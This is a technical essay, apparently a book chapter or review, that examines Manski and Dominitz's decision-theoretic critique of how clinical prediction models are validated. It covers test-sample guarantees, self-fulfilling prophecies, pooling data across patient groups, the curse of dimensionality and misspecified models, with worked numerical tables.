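Suppose a researcher fits a model and then tests it on 1,000 new patients, chosen at random from the population in which doctors will use it. Each patient is an independent trial with the same probability of an error, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The probability that the error rate in the test differs from the error rate in the whole population by δ or more is at most 2 × exp(−2 × 1,000 × δ²), which equals 5% when δ is 0.043. With 95% confidence, the two rates are within 4.3 percentage points of each other. The normal approximation gives a margin of at most 3.1 points, or 1.9 points if the error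 rate is near 10%.

This statement is about millions of people who were not in the test. It holds whether the model has one covariate or 16,000, and whether or not anyone understands how the model works. The researcher doesn't need to specify a state space, because the test patients come from the true state of nature, whatever it is. But a maximum regret is only as reliable as the researcher's list of possible states, so Breiman's suspicion of assumed models applies to it too.

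A test sample can also show which of two treatment rules is better. Suppose 1,000 of the surgeon's patients have had biopsies that show who has cancer, and that each needless operation counts as a loss of 0.1 and each missed cancer as a loss of 0.9. The average loss per patient is 0.025 lower from operating on the higher-risk group than from never operating, and with 1,000 patients the standard error of that difference is about 0.008. The better rule would therefore have the lower average loss in more than 99% of such samples.

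Manski concedes part of this in a footnote. If a well-understood sampling process generated the data and the researcher split them at random, he writes, classical statistics should in principle be able to analyse the test. He is less hopeful about data that were collected haphazardly, as hospital records often are, and least hopeful when the training and test data were collected separately, both haphazardly. But Dominitz and Manski repeat the general criticism in their 2026 paper without this qualification.

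Their case is stronger on three other points. The guarantee covers only the population the test patients came from. It also covers only the one fitted model, so it does not show how the same method would do if another hospital applied it to its own 1,000 records. A researcher choosing a method or planning a study needs to know that, though a surgeon about to use a particular model does not. Cross-validation helps the researcher somewhat. If Bates and colleagues are right about what it estimates, it approximates the average over training samples that Wald wanted, but only for the true state of nature and not for the whole state space.

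The guarantee also concerns an average over patients. If 20 of the 1,000 test patients are women over 75 with a previous stroke, the same inequality bounds the error rate for such women only to within 30 points. With more covariates, few or no test patients will share all of a given patient's characteristics. A model with a 5% error rate might be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 2% of the population. The doctor in Manski's problem wants the best treatment for patients who share one set of covariates, and a single overall score is least helpful for that choice.

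A reviewer of the 2024 paper raised a different objection: whatever the authors thought of its rigour, machine learning had produced "breakthroughs that would have been unimaginable 15 years ago", several of which the reviewer listed. Dominitz and Manski agree that predictions for stable populations have improved remarkably. They credit larger data sets, faster computers and new methods, above all deep neural networks, and see no direct contribution from testing on held-out data. They seem to give testing too little credit. Researchers kept the methods that scored well, and without some measure of performance on new cases, nobody could have known that random forests beat single trees, or by how much. Still, the reviewer's examples show that testing helps people find good predictors, not that doctors make better decisions with them.

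### The heart-attack study

Dominitz and Manski cite one ambitious study as an example of the practice they criticize. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, examines emergency doctors whose patients have symptoms that may point to a heart attack. The doctor must decide whether to order an invasive and expensive test, such as threading a catheter into the heart, to look for a new blockage in the coronary arteries. Ordering the test corresponds to aggressive treatment.

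They used data from almost 250,000 emergency visits, with over 16,000 covariates for each patient. They fitted gradient-boosted trees and a regression that drops most of its covariates, each separately to patients whom doctors had tested and to those they had not. They tuned these four models by five-fold cross-validation on 70% of the data, combined their predictions with a logistic regression on another 5%, and kept the last 25% to compare the combined model with the doctors.

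Mullainathan and Obermeyer found mistakes in both directions. Doctors tested many patients with a low predicted risk, and the tests found nothing. They also failed to test some patients with a high predicted risk, who went on to have serious heart trouble or die. Doctors can see things that are not in the records, such as a patient's colour or breathing, and these could justify their decisions. To address this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the fact that some shifts order more tests than others, so similar patients have different chances of a test depending on when they arrive. This comparison supported the same conclusions.

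Dominitz and Manski see the study as showing how far researchers now accept validation methods that lack a theoretical foundation. They also admit that nobody can yet compute maximum regret for a problem with so many covariates and such complicated models. Their criticism seems to apply less to this study than to a prediction competition, because Mullainathan and Obermeyer did more than measure accuracy. They used the held-out patients to ask whether different decisions would have made people better off, and checked the answer against variation unrelated to the model. The main weakness of the test sample here is instead that it does not show untested patients' arteries, so the researchers had to infer missed blockages from what happened to these patients later.

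### Accurate models that harm patients

In Manski's problem, treatment does not change whether the patient has the disease. Many clinical models predict an outcome that treatment does change, such as survival. Treatment decisions based on such a model can harm patients in ways that make its predictions more accurate.

Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 30% of the first group and 70% of the second survive for a year. Without it, only 10% and 65% would. A model fitted to the hospital's records correctly predicts survival rates of 30% and 70%. To spare patients a treatment it considers pointless, the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted chance of surviving the year is below 50%.

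| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 30% | 10% |
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Misclassification rate | 30% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Both scores improve even though twenty more patients die. The hospital has made the prediction of poor survival come true for the patients with fast-growing tumours, who had the most to gain from treatment. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues have analysed such models formally and call them harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. They also show that good calibration doesn't prove that a model is useful, because a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it cannot have changed the outcomes. In the example, checking calibration would have revealed the problem, since the model predicts 30% survival for a group in which 10% now survive, but a hospital that monitored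 only the AUC would see an improvement.

A decision theorist would have caught the mistake by asking how each group fares with and without radiotherapy. The hospital's records could not show how patients fare without it, because every patient in them had received it.

### Models at new hospitals

A model can also fail simply because the patients are different. Suppose a yes-or-no test for cancer has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. At the hospital that developed it, 20% of patients have cancer, so the positive predictive value is 50%, meaning that half of those who test positive are ill. At a clinic where 2% of patients have cancer, the positive predictive value is 7.5%, even though the sensitivity and specificity are the same. A surgeon with a threshold of 10% should operate after a positive result at the hospital, but wait or order a further test at the clinic.

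Sensitivity and specificity may also change at a new hospital, because its equipment, records and treatment habits differ. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, the medical-records company Epic, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63 in over 38,000 hospital stays. At a cut-off in the range Epic recommended, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Part of the difference in AUC may come from how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis, and the study covered only one hospital system.

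Such failures support Dominitz and Manski's argument that researchers should say in advance how far the population that receives the predictions may differ from the one that supplied the data. But it took another test sample to discover this failure, because no calculation from the developer's data could have shown what the AUC would be in Michigan. A hospital that already has a model can guard against such failures more easily by trying it on a few thousand of its own patients before acting on its alerts than by listing every population that might exist. A test of that size can also measure the false alarms and missed cases that its doctors care about.

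## Using data on patients who differ from the one being treated

A dataset of a few thousand patients may include only a handful who are similar to the one a doctor is treating. Chance has a large effect on an estimate based on that handful alone. Adding other patients makes the sample larger but brings in people whose risk may be different.

### Why other patients' outcomes need a link

Manski starts with two groups, such as women and men who are alike in everything else the doctor can observe. The doctor is treating a woman. A state of nature is now a pair of illness probabilities, p₀ for women and p₁ for men. The doctor has data on N₀ women, of whom n₀ were ill, and N₁ men, of whom n₁ were ill.

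If every pair of illness probabilities for men and women is possible, the men's data provide no information about the woman's risk. If 40% of men are ill, the chance of finding three ill men among ten, or any other number, is the same whether 20% or 60% of women are ill, so the count can't help a doctor tell which is true. A doctor who uses the men's data anyway is assuming, explicitly or not, some link between the groups.

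One way to state a link is to limit how far the two probabilities may differ. This is the *bounded-variation assumption*:

p₁ + λ₋ ≤ p₀ ≤ p₁ + λ₊

The doctor chooses the two limits. If she thinks that women's and men's risks differ by at most 10 percentage points in either direction, λ₋ is −0.1 and λ₊ is 0.1. The limits need not be symmetric. In an example about 50-year-old men with high blood pressure, Manski conjectures that the probability of dying before 70 is at least as high for black men as for white men, and suggests that one might also believe the difference is at most 0.2. The limits are then 0 and 0.2.

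The value of the other group's data depends on how much the two groups' risks can differ. Suppose the treatment threshold is 1/2, a doctor has observed one man and no women, and the woman's risk is within λ of the man's in either direction. If the doctor treats the woman when the man was ill and not otherwise, the maximum regret is ¼ × (½ + λ)² for λ up to ½. When λ is 0, meaning the two risks are equal, this is 0.0625, the same as for one observation of a woman. It rises to 0.09 when λ is 0.1, 0.16 when λ is 0.3, and 0.25 when λ is 0.5, which is the same as for deciding by coin toss.

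### From full pooling to none

With data on both groups, the doctor could use the share of ill patients among all of them (full pooling) or only among the women (no pooling). Between these, she can count each woman's outcome more heavily than each man's:

estimate of p₀ = (w₀n₀ + w₁n₁) / (w₀N₀ + w₁N₁), where w₁ = 1 − w₀

A weight w₀ of 0.5 gives full pooling, and a weight of 1 ignores the men. If 5 of 10 women and 3 of 10 men are ill, the estimate is 0.40 with full pooling and 0.50 with no pooling. With a weight of 0.75, each woman counts as much as three men, and the estimate is 0.45.

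Statisticians see this as a trade-off between variance and bias, because adding data on men makes the estimate less variable but pulls it towards the men's probability. With full pooling, the bias is at most the limit λ times the men's share of the sample. Statisticians usually pick the weight that gives the smallest mean squared error, and most of their theory describes what happens as samples become very large. Manski instead uses the grid search described earlier to compute maximum regret for the actual sample size, and picks the weight that minimizes it.

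### Bleeding in immune thrombocytopenia

Manski's example is immune thrombocytopenia, an autoimmune disease that lowers the platelet count and makes bleeding more likely. When a patient with the disease comes to an emergency department, the doctor has to judge whether the patient has a critical bleed, such as one inside the skull. Aggressive treatment stops a critical bleed but has side effects. He sets the welfare of treatment at 0.6, so the threshold is 0.4. The doctor believes that a female patient's probability of a critical bleed is between 0.2 and 0.6, and that the probability for otherwise similar men differs from hers by at most 0.1.

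| Women | Men | Full pooling (w₀ = 0.5) | w₀ = 0.8 | No pooling (w₀ = 1) | Best weight | Maximum regret at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.065 | 0.863 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.751 | 0.030 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.752 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.911 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.858 | 0.021 |
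| 30 | 10 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.800 | 0.016 |

With 10 women and 10 men, maximum regret is 0.041 with full pooling, 0.040 with no pooling and 0.030 with the best weight. For example, when 50% of women and 40% of men have critical bleeds, the doctor should treat the woman, and each failure to do so is a loss of 0.1. The doctor wrongly waits in 41% of samples with full pooling, because the men's data lower the estimate, and in 38% if she ignores the men, because ten women are a small sample. The best weight reduces this to 30%.

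In the table, data on 10 women and 10 men, at the best weight, give about the same maximum regret as data on 15 women alone, so the 10 men's data help about as much as data on five more women would. Data on 30 men help about as much as data on 10 more women. With full pooling, going from 10 men to 30 slightly raises maximum regret, because the additional men's data outweigh the data on the 10 women.

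Doubling both groups cuts maximum regret by a factor of about √2 and moves the best weight closer to 1. More data reduce the effect of chance, but not the difference between women and men. For example, if 36% of women and 46% of men have critical bleeds, a doctor who fully pools huge and equal samples would find a share of 41% and treat every woman. Her maximum regret would approach 0.05, which is higher than with 20 of each. If she used only the women's data, it would approach zero.

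The figures hold up fairly well. Manski's working paper of October 2021 has the same table as the final text. Exact binomial sums match the no-pooling column to within about 0.001, except for the sample with five women, where the exact value is 0.0636 and the table gives 0.065. The published numbers tend to be slightly high because Manski simulated the chance of a mistake in each state and then took the largest result, which tends to come from a state where the simulation overestimated that chance. He also describes searching over weights in steps of 0.01, which could not have produced a best weight of 0.751. The exact weight matters little with 10 women and 10 men, where any weight from 0.7 to 0.9 gives 0.030 or 0.031. It matters more with 5 women and 15 men, where the best weight gives 0.034 but weights of 0.8 and 0.9 both give 0.039.

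The table's inputs are illustrative. Dominitz and Manski later reprinted it, with the same inputs, for a doctor deciding whether to refer a woman with cirrhosis to a liver specialist. The table therefore shows how the method works and is not evidence about either disease.

Dominitz and Manski also use the table to warn that choosing the weight by cross-validation could nearly double maximum regret. That increase matches the row with 5 women and 15 men, where ignoring the men gives 0.065 and the best weight gives 0.034. But cross-validation would choose different weights in different samples. This procedure is itself a statistical decision function, so they could have computed its maximum regret and compared it with 0.034, but they did not.

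### When the overall rate is known

A doctor may also know how common a disease is in the whole population. Public records might show how many people have cirrhosis and how many are obese, but not how many obese people have cirrhosis. Let r₀ and r₁ be the two groups' shares of the population and p the overall illness rate. The overall rate is the weighted average of the groups' rates, a rule called the law of total probability:

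p = r₀p₀ + r₁p₁

Solving for the first group's rate gives p₀ = (p − r₁p₁)/r₀. The other group's rate p₁ must be between 0 and 1, and p₀ must be too, so

max[0, (p − r₁)/r₀] ≤ p₀ ≤ min(1, p/r₀)

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published this bound in 1953. Suppose that half the population is ill and that the groups make up 70% and 30% of the population. The rate in the larger group must be at least (0.5 − 0.3)/0.7, or 29%, and at most 0.5/0.7, or 71%. The rate in the smaller group could be anything from 0% to 100%.

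With a threshold of 1/2, the bound does not determine how to treat patients in the larger group, but it reduces the maximum regret of treating everyone to 0.21, compared with 0.50 for a doctor without any sample.

Manski then adds a sample from each group. If 6 of 10 patients in the larger group and 4 of 10 in the smaller group are ill, the sample shares imply an overall rate of 54%, which contradicts the known rate of 50%. He therefore uses constrained least squares. Among the pairs of group rates consistent with the known overall rate, he chooses the pair with the smallest squared error relative to the data. In this example, the estimates are 55% for the larger group and 38% for the smaller one.

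For a patient in the larger group, he reports a maximum regret of 0.011 with 10 patients from each group and 0.008 with 20 from each. A doctor who had data on only the 10 patients from the larger group, and who tossed a coin to break ties, would have a maximum regret of about 0.027.

Most of the improvement comes from the smaller group. Since the overall rate is fixed, each additional percentage point of illness in the larger group means about 2.3 (70/30) points less in the smaller one. Any departure from 50% is therefore 2.3 times as large in the smaller group, and one patient from it is about as informative as 5.4 (70/30 squared) patients from the larger group. Under bounded variation, by contrast, data on men are never more useful for treating a woman than data on women.

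The method needs an accurate overall rate for the same population. If the true rate were 45% and the doctor used 50%, her estimate for the larger group would be about 6 points too high. Records that miss undiagnosed cases would make her estimate too low.

### Many covariates

So far the doctor has had two groups of patients, but each additional yes-or-no covariate doubles the number of groups. Ten such covariates divide patients into 1,024 groups, and twenty divide them into over a million. With 10,000 patients, there would be on average about ten patients per group with ten covariates, and about one for every hundred groups with twenty.

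Covariates measured on a scale cause the same difficulty. If five of them are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a patient counts as similar when she is within 0.1 on each, then about one patient in 3,000 is similar to someone in the middle of the range. With ten covariates, about one in ten million are. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this the *curse of dimensionality*.

Breiman thought statisticians were too afraid of having many covariates. They usually cut the number before fitting a model, but he argued that each covariate may hold a little information and that "dimensionality can be a blessing". He recommended adding thousands of new features computed from the original ones. He cited a program by Yali Amit and Donald Geman for reading handwritten numerals, which used many thousands of small geometric features and over 1,000 decision trees. They trained it on 100,000 images,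 and it misread 0.7% of 50,000 others, close to the limit of human accuracy. Breiman also ran a random forest on 81 lymphoma samples with measurements of 4,682 genes and reported a low error rate.

Breiman did not think that adding features was always harmless. Another of his examples was the support vector machine, which separates two classes of cases with a boundary in a space of many features. Products of up to four of 30 covariates give about 40,000 features. When some boundary separates the training cases perfectly, a theorem by Vladimir Vapnik shows that the expected error rate on new cases is at most the expected number of *support vectors*, the training cases nearest the boundary, divided by N − 1, where N is the number of training cases. With 5,001 training cases and an average of 200 support vectors, the limit is 4%. But the number of support vectors grows with the number of features,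 and Breiman warned that a boundary that was too complex would predict badly.

Dominitz and Manski reply that Breiman's optimism "cannot be completely realistic". As the number of covariates grows, a prediction for a patient must rely more on people who differ from her, and their outcomes are informative only under an assumption that links their risks to hers. A logit model contains such an assumption, because a few coefficients determine the probability for every combination of covariates. Other researchers assume that similar patients have similar risks, or that only a few covariates matter.

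The two sides are partly answering different questions. Vapnik's theorem limits the error rate averaged over all new cases. It requires no assumption about how the groups are related, because the number of support vectors reflects how orderly the data are. But it covers only the average, as a score on a test sample does. The doctor in Manski's problem needs the illness probability for one set of covariates, and Dominitz and Manski are right that she cannot estimate it without an assumption.

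### The assumption behind deep networks

Deep neural networks often predict well from inputs with thousands of dimensions. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, attribute this to the compositional sparsity of the functions being learned. A function is *compositionally sparse* if it consists of a few simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few inputs.

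For example, a table of illness probabilities for eight yes-or-no covariates has 256 entries. If the probability comes from combining the covariates in pairs, then the four yes-or-no results in pairs, and then the last two, it takes only seven steps with four cases each, or 28 entries. With 20 covariates combined in this way, there are 76 entries instead of over a million. All the covariates still affect the probability, but a network with a similar layered structure has far less to learn.

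Schmidt-Hieber (2017) supports part of this argument in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* by proving that a well-designed deep network with few active connections can learn a function with a suitable compositional structure at nearly the fastest rate any method can guarantee as the sample grows. This holds even if the network has more potential parameters than there are observations.

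Shamir (2020) praised Schmidt-Hieber's paper but objected that "we have replaced a 'curse of dimensionality' effect with a 'curse of sparsity'". The paper's guarantee depends on an assumption about the true function, and the curse of dimensionality returns if that assumption fails. Dominitz and Manski add that it is unsurprising when a predictor with the same structure as the true function approximates it well.

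Poggio and Fraser state that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has a compositionally sparse representation, so assuming compositional sparsity would exclude very little. *Position* (2025) goes further, arguing that this property explains how deep networks can represent functions, learn them and generalize to new cases.

But even if a sparse representation exists, a network may not be able to find it from a limited number of patients. A good cipher, for example, is quick to compute but designed so that nobody can learn it from examples. A doctor also can't tell from the argument how many patients would be enough for her disease. In an earlier paper, from 2017, Poggio and colleagues conjectured that images and language have this structure because of how the human brain is wired. Even if that is correct, it gives no reason to expect the same structure in the relationship between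 blood tests and cancer.

Dominitz and Manski offer the path of an object under gravity as a counterexample, since it depends on every other mass in the universe at once. This objection seems weak, because in Newton's theory the total force is a sum of pulls that each involve only two bodies, and a computer can add them one at a time. Compositional sparsity allows every input to matter as long as each step combines only a few values. Dominitz and Manski are more convincing when they say they are less sure than Poggio that the unknown functions in practical problems have this property.

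### Does bounded variation escape the curse?

Manski argues that adding covariates does not always worsen estimates based on bounded variation. In the bleeding example, the doctor might also record whether each patient's platelet count is very low. Fewer women in her sample would then match her patient exactly, but she may be willing to assume that women and men with very low counts differ by at most 0.05, instead of 0.1, because they are more alike. She may also have to allow a wider gap between patients with very low counts and the rest. Some limits become tighter and others looser, so the new covariate may improve or worsen the estimate, depending on the disease.

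The weighted average extends to this case, with one weight for each group, and the doctor can again choose the weights that minimize maximum regret. Manski gives the formula but no numerical example with more than two groups.

Maximum regret leaves out one benefit of the additional covariate, the one Breiman had in mind. Suppose 40% of the women have critical bleeds, exactly the threshold, so that treating and waiting both give an average welfare of 0.60. If the rate is 60% among the half with very low platelet counts and 20% among the rest, a doctor who knows this treats only the women with very low counts, and average welfare rises to 0.70. Regret is measured against the best decision available given the covariates she uses, so adding a covariate also raises the standard, and her maximum regret could go up even though her patients do better.

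With a million groups, a clinician also cannot set a separate, credible limit on the difference in risk between each pair. She would need a general rule, perhaps one that allows risks to differ more between patients who are less alike. This is close to the smoothness assumption that produces the curse of dimensionality, although her rule would limit differences at any distance and not only between near neighbours.

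The computation grows faster than the number of groups, because each group adds an unknown probability to the state of nature. With 50 possible values for each probability, two groups give 2,500 possible states and four give over six million, before the analyst applies any limits. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that prediction problems with many covariates may be hard to compute, and they ask machine-learning researchers to help make them tractable.

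## When the prediction model is wrong

Researchers who have many covariates usually fit a model in which a few coefficients determine every patient's illness probability. If no choice of coefficients reproduces the true probabilities, the model is *misspecified*, and collecting more data will not fix this. Suppose four age groups, from youngest to oldest, have cancer risks of 2%, 4%, 20% and 8%. A logit model with a single coefficient for age cannot produce risks that rise and then fall with age. Even with data on a million patients, it would give the oldest group a higher risk than the third group.

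In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) says that clinical researchers rarely have good reason to believe the models they use most. These are the logit model, which predicts whether people fall ill, and the Cox proportional hazards model, which predicts when. He adds that reviewers and editors at leading medical journals expect these models. Researchers also assume the model is correct when they calculate margins of error, so a narrow interval isn't evidence that it is. Many clinical statisticians would agree that exact models are out of reach. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, describes predictions that are right for every combination of covariates as possible "only in utopia".

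Dominitz and Manski work out how much harm a wrong model can do, and whether a doctor can limit that harm by moving her cut-off. Below, the *threshold* is still t*, and the *cut-off* is the number the doctor compares with the prediction.

### A whole population and an unlimited sample

The earlier calculations were for patients who share one set of covariates. A panel writing a guideline has to make rules for all patients, and it can measure a rule's regret as the average across groups, weighted by group size. If the panel estimates each group's risk separately, it can find the worst case one group at a time. If it fits a single model to all patients, the illness rate among the old affects the coefficients and therefore the predictions for the young, so the panel has to search over combinations of all the groups' risks.

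To simplify the search, Dominitz and Manski let the sample grow without limit. Chance then drops out. The prediction for each group settles at one value, and the doctor chooses rightly or wrongly for that group every time. The *limit maximum regret* is the largest average loss that remains:

limit maximum regret = the maximum, over all states, of Σ (group's share) × |p − t*|, summed over the groups that get the wrong treatment

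This loss comes only from the model and the cut-offs. Dominitz and Manski call the joint choice of the two the prediction-threshold problem.

### When one person predicts and another decides

Suppose the model is correct, and the surgeon whose threshold is 10% uses a cut-off of 30%. She goes wrong with patients whose risk is between the two, and she does most harm at 30%, where each patient who waits loses 0.20. In general, the worst state puts the group's risk at the cut-off, so

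limit maximum regret with a correct model = Σ (group's share) × |t* − cut-off|

This is zero if every group's cut-off equals its threshold, whatever the welfare scores are. A researcher can therefore estimate the risks without knowing how anyone will use them, and pass them on to doctors who supply their own thresholds.

When the model is wrong, the researcher needs to know the doctor's treatment threshold, and the doctor needs to know how the model errs. As the sample grows, the estimates from a misspecified logit model converge to values that depend on how the researcher fits it, for instance by least squares or by maximum likelihood. One fit may suit a doctor with a threshold of 50%, and another a doctor with a threshold of 80%. The cut-off that limits the harm from the model's errors may also differ from the doctor's threshold.

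Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that when predicted probabilities are wrong, some possible decision maker loses by relying on them. With losses scaled from 0 to 1, the largest such loss across all possible decision makers is at most twice the average gap between predicted and true probabilities, and at least the square of that gap divided by 210. For an average gap of 10 percentage points, the lower limit is only about 0.00005, so the theorem does not show that anyone loses much. Removing the gap altogether is hard, though. If a researcher has eight covariates and assumes only that risk varies smoothly with them, halving the worst-case error takes about 1,000 times as many patients.

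Gibbs and Tibshirani therefore pursue a weaker goal, called *omniprediction*. They want a single set of predictions that lets every decision maker do about as well as she would with the best rule for her from a limited set, such as simple formulas. They describe methods that achieve this with roughly as much data as one decision maker would need on her own. The researcher and the doctor can then still work separately, but if none of the rules in the set is good for a particular doctor, the predictions may not be either. A researcher who knows the decision in advance can instead fit the model to the decision itself. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) find that this helps when the model is clearly wrong, but that the usual fit can be better when the model is nearly right.

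Clinical statisticians also don't require a correct model, only *moderate calibration*, which means that, for example, 20% of patients given a prediction of 20% fall ill. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains that, at a given threshold, using a model is better than treating nobody exactly when the illness rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold, and better than treating everybody exactly when the rate among the other patients is below it. Apart from sampling error, a moderately calibrated model meets both conditions, so doctors with any threshold can use it without doing worse on average than they would with no model.

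The guarantee holds only on average over all patients, and only for a shared threshold. A researcher who predicts the overall illness rate for every patient also gives moderately calibrated predictions. For the surgeon's two groups, with risks of 5% and 15%, that researcher would predict 10% for everyone, so the surgeon would treat both groups alike.

### One cut-off for unlike patients

Guidelines often apply the same risk cut-off to everyone, such as 1.7% for breast cancer drugs. Dominitz and Manski show that using a single cut-off can be worse than having no data, even with a perfect model.

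Suppose half the patients are robust and half are frail. Surgery neutralizes the disease in both groups, but U_B is 0.9 for the robust and 0.1 for the frail, so their thresholds are 10% and 90%. The panel sets a single cut-off of 50%. If the true risk is 50% among the robust and just above 50% among the frail, the robust all wait and lose 0.40 each, while the frail all have surgery and lose almost 0.40 each. The limit maximum regret is therefore 0.40.

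A panel with no data would operate on all the robust patients and none of the frail ones. In the worst case, none of the robust patients and all of the frail ones are ill, and each patient loses 0.10. The worst-case loss is four times as large for a panel with a perfect model and a single cut-off, and it is the same for any cut-off between 10% and 90%. With two groups of equal size and thresholds placed symmetrically around 50%, ignoring the data gives the smaller worst-case loss whenever one threshold is below 25% and the other is above 75%.

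This reversal can occur only if some thresholds are below one half and others are above it. If all of them are below, the panel could treat everyone by setting a cut-off of zero, so the best cut-off does at least as well as treating everyone. With thresholds of 1.7% for half the women and 3% for the other half, a single cut-off between them has a limit maximum regret of 0.0065, against 0.0235 for treating everyone. The reversal comes from including patients for whom treatment is nearly as bad as the disease, or worse, such as the women with a past stroke whom the oncologists' guideline excludes from tamoxifen.

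Dominitz and Manski point out that a panel committed to one cut-off could adjust the predictions instead. In the example, it could add 40 points to each robust patient's risk, subtract 40 from each frail patient's, and compare the results with 50%. The decisions would then be perfect, but the adjusted numbers would no longer be probabilities. A robust patient with a 30% risk of cancer would be told her risk was 70%.

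For patients who share a treatment threshold, moving the cut-off has the same effect as rescaling the predictions. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that when a risk score rises with the true illness rate, a rescaled version leads to the best decisions any rescaling can achieve if and only if it is calibrated at the treatment threshold.

### Models that leave patients out

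Two simple kinds of wrong model allow exact answers. In one, the researcher knows the overall illness rate but not the rates by group. Dominitz and Manski say that medical articles often report only the overall rate, such as the share of tumours that are malignant among all patients in a study. Suppose the surgeon with a threshold of 10% has two groups of equal size. If the overall rate is 10% or less, she waits with everyone, and the risk in one group could be as high as 20%. If it is just above 10%, she operates on everyone, and the risk in one group could be zero. Either way, half her patients lose up to 0.10 each, so the limit maximum regret is 0.05, compared with 0.10 without any data.

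A researcher may also extend a model that is right for some groups to the rest. Suppose a study covers 70% of a surgeon's patients, and she assumes the others have the same risk. The study finds a risk of 8%, so she waits with everyone. If all the others have cancer, each loses 0.90, and the average loss across all her patients is 0.27. Operating on everyone without reading the study would have been better, with a maximum regret of 0.10. Following the study for the patients it covers and operating on the others would have reduced the maximum regret to 0.03.

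These figures are based on the assumption that the study provides no information about the patients it left out. Under a bounded-variation assumption that the two risks differ by at most 10 points, extending the study's result also gives 0.03. Whether the surgeon should extrapolate depends on how different she thinks the other patients could be, which she cannot learn from a model fitted to the study alone.

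### Four groups and five predictors

Most wrong models are too complicated for exact formulas, so Dominitz and Manski use a computer. They imagine four equally large groups of patients, numbered 0 to 3, where the number might stand for a level of exposure or an age band. Each group's true risk can take 21 values, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, which gives 21⁴, or 194,481, states of nature. Each group's cut-off can be 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, which gives 6,561 combinations. Evaluating every combination in every state takes about 1.3 billion calculations for each predictor and each set of welfare scores.

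They compare five predictors:

- the overall illness rate, used for everyone;
- a straight line in the group number, fitted by least squares;
- a logit model in the group number, also fitted by least squares;
- a yes-or-no classifier that treats everyone above some group number, or everyone below it, and picks the version with the fewest misclassifications;
- the illness rate in each group, which is the correct model.

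They repeat the calculation for samples of 40, with ten patients per group, by simulating 50 samples in each state. The table gives the maximum regret when U_B is 0.5 for everyone and the cut-off is 50%, the textbook choice.

| Predictor | Any risks possible, limit | Any risks possible, 40 patients | Risk never falls with group number, limit | Risk never falls with group number, 40 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
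| Overall rate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Straight line | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Logit | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Classifier | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Group rates | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Without data, a doctor who has to treat everyone in a group alike has a maximum regret of 0.50. All five predictors improve on that. If she can instead flip a coin for each patient, her maximum regret falls to 0.25. The overall rate is no better than coin-flipping, and the line and the logit model are worse even with unlimited data.

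The line leads to wrong decisions, for example, in the state where the four risks are 95%, 5%, 5% and 100%. The least-squares line through them is almost flat, running from 49% in group 0 through 50.5% and 52% to 53.5% in group 3. The doctor therefore treats groups 1, 2 and 3 and waits with group 0, which is wrong for groups 0, 1 and 2. Each patient in those groups loses 0.45, and the average loss over all four groups is 0.34. The coarse grid makes the line look slightly better than it is, because with finer steps the loss in states of this kind would approach 0.375.

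Moving the cut-off helps a little. The line's limit maximum regret is 0.30 with a cut-off of 30% or 70%, and the logit model's is 0.26 with a cut-off of 60%. Letting the cut-off vary by group lowers the line's limit maximum regret only to 0.29.

The classifier does so well because misclassifications are the right thing to count when U_B is 0.5, where a needless treatment and a missed illness do equal harm. Also, a rule that treats everyone above or below some group number can match any pattern of correct decisions in four groups with at most one mistake, and a mistake in one group causes a loss of at most 0.5 × ¼, or 0.125.

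When U_B is 0.2, the threshold is 80% and the classifier loses its advantage. Its limit maximum regret is then 0.30, compared with 0.15 for the overall rate and 0.20 for waiting with everyone, because it still leads the doctor to treat groups with risks not far above 50%. A classifier built without knowing the threshold would therefore work well for one doctor and badly for the other.

With the same threshold, Dominitz and Manski report a limit maximum regret of 0.40 for the logit model. They call this a curiosity and suspect that their fitting program is partly responsible, since another algorithm gave smaller figures here but much larger ones elsewhere. The program does seem to be at fault. For regret to reach 0.40 with a threshold of 80%, the model would have to predict more than 80% for at least two groups whose true risks are far lower. Its squared error would then be larger than if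 it predicted the overall rate for everyone, which a logit model can also do, so this could not be the least-squares fit. The other logit figures for unrestricted risks may have the same defect.

### Patients who differ in what treatment does to them

Dominitz and Manski also vary welfare between the groups. In their most extreme case, U_B is 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 in groups 0 to 3, so the threshold falls from 90% in group 0 to 10% in group 3. The table gives the limit maximum regret when everyone has the best single cut-off and when each group's cut-off is its own threshold.

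| Predictor | Any risks possible, one cut-off | Any risks possible, own thresholds | Risk never falls, one cut-off | Risk never falls, own thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Straight line | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
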